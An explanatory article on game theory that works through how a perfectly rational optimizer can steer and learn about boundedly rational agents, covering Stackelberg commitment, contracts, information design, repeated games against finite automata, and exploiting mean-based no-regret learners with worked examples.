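# How a Perfectly Rational Agent Can Control a Boundedly Rational One and Learn Through It

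## What does it mean for a rational agent to control a boundedly rational one?

Game theory, contract theory and machine learning all use models in which a perfectly rational agent interacts with a boundedly rational one. The rational agent always picks the action that best serves its goals, and does so without effort. The other agent falls short of this because it has too little computing power, memory, experience or self-control. Researchers have used such models to study police placing checkpoints at an airport, employers writing contracts, and robots helping people who are still learning what they like. They ask what the rational agent can gain from the other, and what it can learn about the other's wishes and mistakes as they interact.

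A rational agent usually controls a boundedly rational one without force, by arranging the conditions under which the other chooses so that the other's own choices serve the rational agent's goals. Sometimes the two agents want the same thing, and then control looks more like help.

### The optimizer and the limited agent

The stronger party, the optimizer, is perfectly rational. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Because the weights come from the agent's own beliefs, perfect rationality "does not require omniscience". The optimizer can work out the consequences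 of any assumption about the other party and still not know which assumption is true. In particular, it may not know what the other party wants or what mistakes that party makes.

As Russell and Subramanian also point out, no real agent meets the definition outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation, which takes time. The optimizer is an idealization, useful mainly for finding out how far an advantage in reasoning could go.

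The boundedly rational agent is the weaker party. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows the difference with a simple search among N options. The perfectly rational procedure evaluates all N and returns the best. A limited agent can inspect only a tiny fraction of them, so it draws options at random and stops at one that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier called this "satisficing". Satisficing doesn't necessarily mean the agent is badly designed, since even the best program its hardware allows will sometimes miss the best option.

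*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls "bounded rationality" "something of a catch-all phrase". It covers human cognitive biases, limits on gathering information and restrictions on the form of a strategy, which have little in common mathematically. A theorem that holds for one kind of limited agent can fail for another, so it is useful to specify the model exactly. Five models are used most often.

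A finite automaton represents limited memory. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, builds it from a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and the opponent's last move. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move, which takes two states. Punishing a defection for exactly three rounds before forgiving it takes at least four states. An unrestricted player has far more strategies to choose from. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts 2^(2^n − 1) strategies when the dilemma lasts n rounds, which is more than two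 billion for five rounds.

Boltzmann response, also called quantal or logit response, represents noisy choice. The agent picks action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b)),

where u is the action's expected utility and the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices follow utility. At zero the agent chooses at random and, as *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) puts it, ignores the other player completely; as β grows without limit the agent approaches perfect choice. The same behaviour results if the agent chooses perfectly but perceives its payoffs with random noise of a particular shape. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, collect estimates of β from experiments with people: one pair of studies found 7.6, and others found values from 4 to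 16, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. At 7.6, a person choosing between two options whose values differ by 0.1 takes the better one about 68% of the time.

A no-regret learner starts out ignorant and adjusts as it plays. Its regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call an algorithm no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. Many standard algorithms qualify, including mean-based ones, which nearly always play the action that has performed best so far. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, argue for this model because real agents often know neither the game's parameters nor the other side's strategy, and so cannot compute a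 perfect reply.

The last two models concern beliefs and time. An agent with biased belief updating departs from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. For example, it might revise its beliefs only half as much as the evidence warrants. An agent with present bias gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, so it might plan on Monday to start saving on Friday but spend the money when Friday comes.

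### A game of commitment

The opening example in Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala's *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* is a small game that shows what a player can gain by controlling another. The leader, here the optimizer, chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
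| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose both players move at the same time. Up earns the leader one point more than Down whatever the follower does, so the leader plays Up. The follower can predict this and plays Left. Up and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, and the leader gets 2 points.

Suppose the leader publicly commits to Down before the follower moves. The follower's best response, the action with the highest expected utility against a given strategy, is Right, which gives it 1 instead of the 0 it would get from Left. The leader gets 3, one point more than before, by giving up its better action. The follower is no worse off.

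The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery. If it plays Up with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best response as long as p is at most one half. The leader then earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where the leader gets 3.5 and the follower's payoff drops to 0.5. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, so this result assumes that it breaks ties in the leader's favour. Without this assumption, the leader can play Up slightly less than half the time and get almost as much.

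The 3.5 is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a possibly random strategy when the other player best-responds to it. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed that a firm able to commit to a production quantity has an advantage over its rival. According to Letchford and colleagues, a leader who can commit to a lottery never gets less than it would in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Committing to a single fixed action carries no such guarantee. In matching pennies, for example, a player who announces "heads" beforehand will lose to an opponent who best-responds. Los Angeles International Airport has used a program based on this kind of calculation to randomize its road checkpoints and canine patrols.

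Repeating the game can replace the public announcement. If the leader plays Up with probability 49% in every round without announcing it, the follower's average payoff is 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right. A follower that kept playing Left would accumulate regret of 0.02 per round. A no-regret learner's average regret must shrink to zero, so such a follower ends up playing Right in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the leader averages about 3.49. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value this way, and that no strategy does better than this value in the long run when the learner has only two actions.

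### Other means of control

An optimizer can control the other party in four ways. It can make commitments, set payments, choose what information the other party receives, or override the other party's action.

Economists treat payments as part of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) states the problem in a general form. The agent knows something the principal does not, such as its own costs or tastes, and takes an action the principal cannot dictate. The principal announces a rule, the agent reports its private information, the principal makes its move and recommends an action, and the agent then does what suits it best. Both payoffs depend on the principal's move, the agent's action and the private information. Contracts, information design and Stackelberg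 games with private information are all special cases, so a single notion of Stackelberg value, the principal's best payoff against an agent that responds perfectly, applies to all of them.

The two-by-two game also illustrates the other means if its payoffs are sums of money. Suppose the leader cannot commit to a move, so everyone expects Up, but it can sign an enforceable promise to pay the follower 1 for choosing Right. The follower then gets 1 from either choice. If it breaks ties in the leader's favor, it chooses Right and the leader nets 4 − 1 = 3, so the contract achieves what the commitment to Down did.

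As an example of control through information, suppose chance picks the row, Up 70% of the time, and only the leader sees the result before the follower moves. With no report from the leader, the follower plays Left and the leader averages 1.7. A leader that can commit to a reporting rule does better by recommending Right whenever the row is Down and in three-sevenths of the cases where it is Up. On hearing "Right", the follower should think the two rows equally likely, so it has no reason to disobey, and the leader's average rises to 2.9. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and the calculation depends heavily on the follower updating its beliefs correctly.

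A blunter means of control is to override the limited agent's choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that intercepts a person's choice and may carry out a different one. The robot's goal is the person's own reward, and it intervenes to correct mistakes. A leader with the same power in the two-by-two game would instead impose Up and Right, taking 4 for itself and leaving the follower with 0. The effect of overriding on the limited agent therefore depends on whose goals the optimizer serves, more directly than with the other means of control.

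### Three ways to learn about the other party

Every calculation so far has used the follower's payoffs. An optimizer that doesn't know them has to infer them from the follower's behaviour. It can do this just by watching, which Chan and colleagues call an "inverse bandit" problem. A bandit is a set of slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. In the inverse problem, an observer sees which arms a person pulls over time and tries to work out what each arm is worth to that person, who is still learning this too.

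A leader can also probe, choosing its moves partly for what the follower's reply will reveal. In Letchford and colleagues' method, the leader commits to one lottery after another and notes the follower's best response to each. In the two-by-two game, a follower that answers Right when Up has probability 0.25 and Left when it has probability 0.75 must switch somewhere between those values. Ten more probes, each halving the remaining interval, locate the switch to within about 0.0005, and the leader can then commit just below it. The method assumes that the follower thinks only of the current round, or that a new follower arrives each time, so that no follower has a motive to mislead the leader.

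Finally, the optimizer can learn by acting through the other party. In the robot's case, the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward. The robot's choices therefore determine which rewards the person sees, and the robot learns something about those rewards from the person's next suggestion.

### When the follower makes mistakes

The commitment game assumed a follower that responds perfectly. Now suppose the leader faces a Boltzmann follower whose β it knows. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) also sets up this problem for games of this form. If the leader plays Up with probability p, the follower chooses Right with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(2p − 1))). Right gives the leader two extra points in either row, so the leader's expected payoff is 1 + p + 2/(1 + exp(β(2p − 1))).

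With β = 2, the even mix that was worth 3.5 is now worth 2.5. A plain commitment to Down brings about 2.76, because the follower then plays Right 88% of the time. The true optimum is to play Up about 6% of the time, for a payoff barely higher. The same formula gives the leader's payoffs for other followers:

| Follower | Always Down | Even mix | Best commitment | Payoff from the best commitment |
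|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, β = 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | Up always | 3.00 |
| β = 2 | 2.76 | 2.50 | Up 6% of the time | 2.77 |
| β = 7.6 | 3.00 | 2.50 | Up 28% of the time | 3.21 |
| Perfect best response | 3.00 | 3.50 | Up 50% of the time | 3.50 |

The even mix earns the leader 2.5 at every finite β, because it makes the follower exactly indifferent, and an indifferent Boltzmann follower chooses each action with equal probability. The extra point in the perfectly rational case comes entirely from the tie-breaking convention. The leader's payoff from the best commitment also doesn't rise steadily with the follower's rationality. The leader earns more from a random follower than from one with β = 2, since a random follower ignores the leader's commitment and the leader therefore has no reason not to play Up.

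Poor information does the same damage as poor judgment. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) concerns followers that see only a limited number of the leader's moves and must estimate its strategy from them. The ideal commitment can then be a bad one, because the leader's payoff jumps at exactly that point. In the two-by-two game, a follower that watches an odd number of draws from the even mix and trusts the majority will conclude half the time that Up is more likely. It then plays Left, which brings the leader's payoff back to 2.5.

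A cautious leader could plan for the worst instead of trying to predict the follower's mistakes. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), the follower may choose any action whose utility is within a small margin of the best, and the leader assumes it will choose the one that hurts the leader most. With a margin of 0.2, the leader should play Up just under 40% of the time, which secures almost 3.4. This approach requires much less knowledge of the follower than the Boltzmann model does, but it still assumes that the follower's errors stay within the margin. The follower with β = 2 sometimes makes mistakes that lower its utility by far more than 0.2. Against that follower, the leader earns about 2.60 with the cautious plan, less than it would by committing to Down.

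A mistake that barely lowers the follower's payoff can have a large effect on the leader's. In a game from Wu and colleagues, one of the follower's actions always gives it 0.9 and the other always gives it 1. A perfect follower always takes the better action, so the leader only has to compare its own two rows for that action. The first row gives the leader 0.9 and the second gives it 1.1, so it picks the second. But if the follower takes the worse action, the leader gains 100 with the first row and loses 99 with the second. When β is 7.6, the follower makes this mistake about 32% of the time, so the leader loses about 31 points on average with the second row and would gain about 32 with the first.

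## Does unlimited computing power guarantee an advantage over a limited opponent?

In the games above, the optimizer lost out when it misjudged how the other player would err. Repeating a game should prevent such misjudgments, because the optimizer can study its opponent for as long as it likes. Suppose an optimizer that can use any strategy repeats a game forever against a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of internal states. The optimizer can often work out exactly how the automaton behaves and give the best possible reply, but in some games it still ends up with less than the automaton does.

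### Learning an automaton by experiment

Each player's payoff is its average per round over the endless game, so payoffs from any finite opening stretch don't affect it. Against an automaton the optimizer already knows, some best reply is always a simple cycle of moves repeated forever, as Freund, Kearns and colleagues note in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (1995), and the optimizer can find that cycle quickly. Suppose the automaton plays tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Cooperating forever earns the optimizer 3 per round, defecting forever earns 1 after the first round, and alternating between the two averages 2, so the optimizer should cooperate.

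Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study an optimizer that doesn't know which automaton it faces. They assume the automaton is connected, meaning that some sequence of the optimizer's moves can take it from any state to any other. They prove that the optimizer then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other strategy against every connected automaton. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no dominant strategy when the opponent is unrestricted. Even constant defection, which is dominant in a single round, does badly against tit for tat.

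A strategy of this kind can start with small automata and move on to larger ones. When both players have two actions, there are 64 possible two-state automata and 312.5 million with five states, though many of these play identically. The optimizer lists every automaton with up to n states, in every state it might now occupy. Whenever two candidates would answer some sequence of moves differently, the optimizer plays that sequence and rules out the candidates that the replies contradict. After finitely many experiments, the remaining candidates all behave alike from then on. The optimizer plays the best cycle against them for much longer than the next batch of experiments will take, then raises n by one and starts over. Once n reaches the automaton's true size, the optimizer always returns to a best cycle after experimenting, and experiments take up a shrinking share of the rounds. Its average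 payoff converges to what it would have earned if it had known the automaton from the start, which is the most any strategy can earn.

Experimenting on a connected automaton is safe because the optimizer can always return it to its earlier state in a finite number of rounds. If the optimizer tests tit for tat with a defection, for example, the automaton defects in return, but one cooperative move gets it to cooperate again.

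The optimizer can't skip the experiments either. Some automata defect until the other player cooperates twice in a row. If the optimizer mistook such an automaton for one that always defects, and so always defected itself, it would never see evidence against its belief.

### Blackmail by the weaker player

Because the optimizer's strategy is dominant, anyone who chooses an automaton can predict that the optimizer will learn it and best-respond. Gilboa and Samet show that in some cases the weaker player can use this to "blackmail" the stronger one. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, is a simple example. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the automaton's.

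| | Automaton swerves | Automaton goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Optimizer goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the automaton has a single state and always goes straight. The optimizer experiments, finds that it can't make the automaton swerve, and then swerves itself, because it gets 1 for swerving and 0 for going straight. The automaton gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. The optimizer could have guaranteed itself that 1 by swerving from the first round, without learning anything.

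The optimizer cannot credibly threaten to go straight forever unless it has some way to make itself unable to adapt. If it were sure to go straight forever, and whoever picks the automaton knew this, the best automaton to pick would be one that always swerves. The optimizer would then get 4, and this pair of strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. But a perfectly rational optimizer that actually met the always-straight automaton would do better to swerve, so the person picking the automaton can disregard the threat.

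A slightly larger automaton can blackmail the optimizer in the prisoner's dilemma as well. It has three states, cooperating in A and defecting in B and P. From A, it moves to B if the optimizer cooperates and to P if the optimizer defects. It moves from P to B, and from B to A, only when the optimizer cooperates, and otherwise stays where it is. An optimizer that always cooperates alternates between earning 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5. If it defects in A, it earns 4 but must then cooperate for two rounds at 0 before the automaton returns to A, for an average of 1.33. Constant defection averages 1. The optimizer's best reply is therefore to cooperate in every round, even when the automaton defects, which gives the automaton an average of 3.5, compared with 3 under tit for tat.

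Whoever chooses the automaton is in effect the leader in a Stackelberg game. In Chicken, the leader's Stackelberg value is 4, the same payoff the automaton earns.

This kind of blackmail takes some foresight, which a player can have even with only three states of memory. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it. On one interpretation he offers, the players have unbounded abilities but use bounded devices, such as computers, to carry out their strategies. The blackmailer fits this description well, since it plans as carefully as the optimizer does and is limited only in execution.

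### Games of pure conflict

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The optimizer wins 1 from the automaton if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The automaton has no way to threaten the optimizer, because whichever side it shows, the optimizer only has to predict that side and show the same to win the round.

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a way to predict even an opponent that can run any polynomial-time program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The optimizer lists all such programs and assumes it faces the first. Each time it loses a round, it moves on to the next. Eventually it reaches a program that predicts every remaining move, and it never loses again. It needs no separate experiments, because a wrong prediction immediately causes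 a loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the optimizer can forever hold a wrong belief about what the opponent would do in other circumstances.

Gilboa and Samet prove a more general result for repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Against any finite automaton, connected or not, the optimizer has a strategy that drives the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, or maxmin, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, this level is 0 for a player that can flip a fair coin each round, but −1 for one that must choose a single action. The theorem uses the lower level because the optimizer can predict a deterministic automaton's moves once it has learned the machine. Picking the automaton at random before the game doesn't help, since the optimizer will find out which one it is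 facing.

An automaton that can randomize during play avoids this outcome. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, calls the theory of zero-sum games between such automata "trivial and not of much interest". In matching pennies, a one-state automaton that flips a fair coin each round averages 0 against any opponent, however powerful. A deterministic automaton does badly because it is predictable. Having little memory does not hurt an automaton in this game if it can randomize.

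### Experiments that can't be undone

In games that aren't zero-sum, the optimizer's dominant strategy depends on connectedness. Consider two automata for the prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates forever if the optimizer cooperates in the first round and defects forever if it doesn't. The other does the reverse. An optimizer that makes the right opening move can then earn 4 per round by defecting against a permanent cooperator, while one that makes the wrong move earns 1. No opening move is right against both automata, so no strategy can be dominant. Fortnow and Whang call such opponents "vengeful" because they may punish a player forever for one early action. A more familiar example cooperates until the optimizer first defects and then defects forever. An optimizer that defects once to test that automaton earns 2 points less in every later round.

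Fortnow and Whang extend Gilboa and Samet's result to all finite automata by relaxing the standard. They allow the optimizer a "grace period" of finite length and compare its strategy only with others that make the same moves during that period. By this standard, the optimizer has a strategy that is good against every finite automaton. It first steers the automaton into a set of states that the automaton can't leave and in which every state can be reached from every other, and then learns as before. This standard is lenient, because an optimizer stuck at 1 per round by its first move still counts as playing optimally. Every strategy that would have avoided the trap is excluded from the comparison. An optimizer with beliefs about how common each kind of vengeful automaton is could choose its opening move by expected utility, but how well it did would depend on those beliefs, which it couldn't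 get from computing power.

An opponent can also be vengeful without singling out any particular move. Freund and colleagues study a game they call "contract", in which both players choose 0 or 1 and the learner earns 1 only when both choose 1. Predicting the opponent is enough to do well at matching pennies, but in contract the learner must also get the opponent to choose 1 often. Some of the opponents they consider choose 1 only if the learner has recently made a sacrifice, giving up its payoff by choosing 0 in a round when the opponent chose 1.

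Suppose the opponent chooses 1 only if the learner made a sacrifice exactly two or three rounds earlier, and the game begins just after a sacrifice. A greedy learner that always chooses 1 receives a payoff in rounds two and three. After that, the sacrifice is too old to count, so the opponent never chooses 1 again and the learner can't make another sacrifice. A learner that makes a sacrifice in round two and every second round after that receives a payoff in all the rounds between, for an average of one half. Freund and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that earns at least half the best possible payoff against any opponent of this type, even when the opponent's rule is unknown at the start.

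### How long the learning takes

Even when experiments are safe, they can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang show this with an n-state automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player enters a particular sequence of n − 1 moves, then cooperates as long as the other player defects. A cooperative move resets it, so the automaton is connected and Gilboa and Samet's theorem applies. But whatever strategy the optimizer uses, there is some combination it won't enter in the first 2^(n−1) rounds. With 21 states, that is more than a million rounds at a payoff of 1 or less, when 4 was available.

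More computing power wouldn't shorten the search, because the optimizer can only find the combination by playing. The rounds spent searching don't affect the long-run average. But an optimizer that valued each round 0.1% less than the one before would give almost no weight to a reward a million rounds away, and would probably do best not to look for it.

Matching pennies has no such locks. Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that finds a winning cycle against any deterministic automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states. It repeats a probing sequence, uses the replies to guess which state the automaton has reached, and builds a list of winning moves from that state. A loss means the sequence has failed to tell two states apart, so the strategy lengthens it until it can. An automaton with ten states has only 45 pairs of states to tell apart.

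For other games, Freund and colleagues find that learning is efficient if random play visits all of the automaton's states reasonably soon. This condition excludes combination locks. When it holds, their algorithm works for any game, even if the automaton chooses its action at random in each state. The problem is much harder when the automaton also moves between states at random. Even if such an automaton is fully known, approximating the best payoff against it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This doesn't limit the optimizer, which has unlimited computing power by definition, but it does limit any real machine used in its place.

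Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time opponent for the prisoner's dilemma that holds every computable strategy to an average of at most 2.5, however much computing time the strategy uses. The opponent plays in phases, each as long as all the earlier ones together. In each phase it tests whether a certain program, run for a certain number of steps on the history so far, would have produced one particular earlier move of the other player. If so, it defects for the whole phase. A player that is itself a program triggers this defection again and again. A strategy that does the opposite of what each program would do on the tested move earns 4 against this opponent, but no computer could carry it out, so unlimited computing power helps here only if it includes the power to play uncomputable strategies.

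### How much larger must the stronger player be?

A real opponent of a small automaton would be a larger automaton. Ben-Porath asks how much larger it must be to gain an advantage in a repeated zero-sum game when each player may choose its automaton at random before play begins. If the smaller automaton has n states and the larger has a number polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, the advantage vanishes as n grows, and the smaller player's payoff approaches the value of the one-shot game, which is 0 in matching pennies. An exponentially larger automaton can hold the smaller player down to the payoff that player could guarantee with a single fixed action, which is −1 in matching pennies. Neyman gives a sharper threshold, under which growth like bⁿ for any b above 2 is enough in matching pennies.

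The smaller player, which has n states, defends itself by flipping a coin n times in advance and repeating that sequence forever. With 20 states, it has about a million possible sequences to draw from. An opponent that recorded the first 20 moves and then played them back would need roughly two million states, so 20² = 400 states would be far too few.

Ben-Porath's proof relies on the fact that a single state carries little information about coin flips the automaton hasn't seen. From any one starting state, the larger automaton's chance of winning by a given margin over the next n rounds shrinks exponentially as n grows. Having many possible starting states improves its chances, but it would need exponentially many to offset that decline.

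An unrestricted optimizer would break this defence as soon as it had learned the sequence, so in a game of limited length the automaton mainly has to keep it from doing so before the game ends. Neyman conjectured that the threshold for a game of T rounds lies around T/log T states. If the automaton's size grows faster than that, the unrestricted player gains nothing in the limit, and if it grows more slowly, the automaton's payoff falls to its lower security level.

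### When a limit works as a commitment

The optimizer can learn the automaton completely in both Chicken and matching pennies, but this helps the automaton in Chicken and badly hurts it in matching pennies. This is partly because the automaton's move changes the optimizer's best available payoff only in Chicken. Fortnow and Whang sort their results by whether a game has this property. In Chicken, the optimizer can get 4 if the automaton swerves but only 1 if it goes straight, so the automaton can reward or punish the optimizer. In matching pennies, the optimizer can get 1 whichever move the automaton makes.

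Blackmail requires both the power to punish and an outcome that both players prefer to the punishment, as both prefer 1 and 4 to a crash. In some zero-sum games the automaton's move changes what the optimizer can get, but every reward comes out of the automaton's own payoff, so the automaton gains nothing by offering one.

An agent that commits to a strategy also needs an opponent that notices the commitment and can still give way. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies the strategic advantages of following rules of thumb when an opponent may observe this. If the opponent doesn't notice or can't give way, stubbornness only hurts the agent. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that committing to going straight may be rational for every player, but two players who both commit will both lose.

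Being limited also doesn't guarantee the right commitment. An automaton that always swerves is as simple as one that always goes straight, but it earns 1 while the optimizer earns 4. A limited agent that gets its rule from habit or accident could end up with either rule.

A rule that adapts to experience protects the player using it much less. Suppose the driver who always goes straight began to favour whichever action would have given the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer could then go straight in every round. The other driver would get 0 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so they would soon learn to swerve, and the optimizer would get the payoff of 4.

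## How much can a rational agent extract from an opponent that learns from past payoffs?

Many standard learning algorithms work much like the adaptive driver in Chicken, so an optimizer can predict their next move from the history of play. The optimizer can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. Against some, it can get far more by using the early rounds to set up the learner's mistakes in later ones.

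### What the optimizer can count on

In the two-by-two commitment game, a leader that plays Up 49% of the time eventually leads a no-regret follower to play Right. Deng and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. Let α be the optimizer's best commitment and b the learner's best reply to it, which may only tie for best. They assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions matches or beats whatever the optimizer does. This guarantees a second mix, α′, against which b beats every other action by at least some margin κ. The optimizer plays α with probability 1 − δ and α′ with a small probability δ, so the learner loses at least δκ in each round it plays anything other than b. A learner whose total regret is R can therefore have played other actions in at most R/(δκ) rounds.

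The assumption about dominated actions matters because, if the learner had two actions with identical payoffs, no mix of the optimizer's actions could make the learner prefer the one that suits the optimizer.

In the two-by-two game, α is the even mix, α′ is always Down and κ is 1. Good algorithms keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so suppose the follower's regret is 1,000 after a million rounds. With δ at 0.02, the follower could play Left in up to 50,000 of those rounds. A larger δ reduces that number but moves the leader further from the ideal mix. The best compromise is a δ of about 0.06, which guarantees the leader about 3.44 per round, compared with the Stackelberg value of 3.5. To choose this mix, the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs, but not which no-regret algorithm the follower uses.

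### When it can get no more

In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, an optimizer facing a no-regret learner can't beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round. Suppose the optimizer in matching pennies shows heads in 60% of the rounds, in any order. A learner that always showed tails would have earned 0.2 per round, so a no-regret learner earns at least nearly that much, and the optimizer loses the same amount. Changing the order of moves doesn't help the optimizer, because the learner still does about as well as the best fixed reply to the optimizer's average mix, and the optimizer gets the rest of the fixed total.

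In other games, the answer depends on a stricter kind of regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner's record with playing one action throughout. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. Let b(t) be the action the learner played in round t, let u(b, t) be what action b would have paid in that round, and let π be a rule that names a substitute for every action. Then

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(π(b(t)), t) − u(b(t), t)],

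where the sum runs over all T rounds. A learner has no swap regret if the expected value of this quantity grows more slowly than T.

Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret holds the optimizer to the Stackelberg value. The rounds can be grouped by the action the learner played. In the rounds where it played b, the optimizer's moves average out to some mix. If another action were a clearly better reply to that mix, the learner would have earned more by playing it instead of b in all those rounds, so it would have swap regret. The learner's action is therefore a best reply to its group's average mix in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The optimizer could have got the same payoff by publicly committing to that mix, and the Stackelberg value is the most that any commitment can yield.

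A learner with only two actions has this protection automatically. It could have changed its play only by replacing everything with Left, replacing everything with Right, or exchanging the two. The gain from the exchange equals the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those would have gained it much, the exchange wouldn't have either.

### How a learner with three actions gets caught

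Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, defined the class of learners that an optimizer can mislead. An action's total is the sum of the payoffs it would have given in every round so far, whether or not the learner played it. An algorithm that runs for T rounds is γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total trails another's by more than γT, the algorithm plays the trailing action with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if γ goes to zero as T grows.

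The best-known mean-based algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × its total payoff so far). This is the Boltzmann formula with past totals in place of expected utility and the step size η in place of β. If η is 0.01, an action whose total is 500 points behind the leader's is less than 1% as likely to be played. Common versions of two other algorithms are also mean-based: EXP3, which uses only the payoffs of the actions it plays, and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds random noise to the totals.

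Deng and colleagues exploit these learners with a game in which the optimizer picks the row and one of the payoffs is a small positive number, set here to 0.1.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. It can't profit by committing to a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 when the learner plays Right and always gets 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer can earn by commitment, is therefore 0.

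Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner's totals change as follows.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Action in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left and Right tie |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Mid and Right tie |

Mid is the learner's best reply in each of the last 500 rounds, but it did so badly in the first half that its total payoff takes the whole second half to recover. Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds, and Right, whose total stays at zero, has the highest total for the remaining 450. A learner that always plays the action with the highest total gives the optimizer 2 points in each of those 450 rounds, or 900 points. In the general version, √γ replaces the 0.1 and shrinks as the game gets longer, so the optimizer's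 total approaches T, or 1 point per round.

Real algorithms take longer to exploit, because they may play any action while the actions' total payoffs are close. Deng and colleagues' bounds guarantee the optimizer only about 0.47 per round when γ is 0.01, and about 0.96 when γ is 0.0001. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) proves that γ can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds if the learner sees only the payoffs of the actions it plays. Up to a constant factor, such a learner would need 100 million rounds to reach a γ of 0.0001.

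The learner has no regret by the usual measure. It earned 50 points from Left, lost them over the next 50 rounds, and then got 0 from Right. Its total of 0 is what it would have earned by playing Mid or Right throughout. Durmann and Kleber show that its regret stays small in general, and conclude that mean-based algorithms are better described as "predictable" than as "exploitable". They have a point, since the learner would also get 0 if the optimizer committed to the even mix and the learner replied with Right. But the learner passed up 450 points by playing Right instead of Mid for the last 450 rounds, which is counted in swap regret but not in ordinary regret.

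### Steering the totals

A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on the totals, so Deng and colleagues treat them as a state that the optimizer steers. If the learner has N actions, the state has N coordinates, and the space of states divides into N regions according to which total is largest. Within a region, the learner plays the action with the largest total. The optimizer's plan is a list of mixes and the share of the game for which it will play each one. While it plays a mix, the state moves in a straight line, and each coordinate changes at a rate equal to the learner's payoff from the corresponding action against that mix. On each stretch of the path, the optimizer gets its mix's payoff against the region's action. Its average payoff is the sum of these payoffs, each weighted by the stretch's share of the game.

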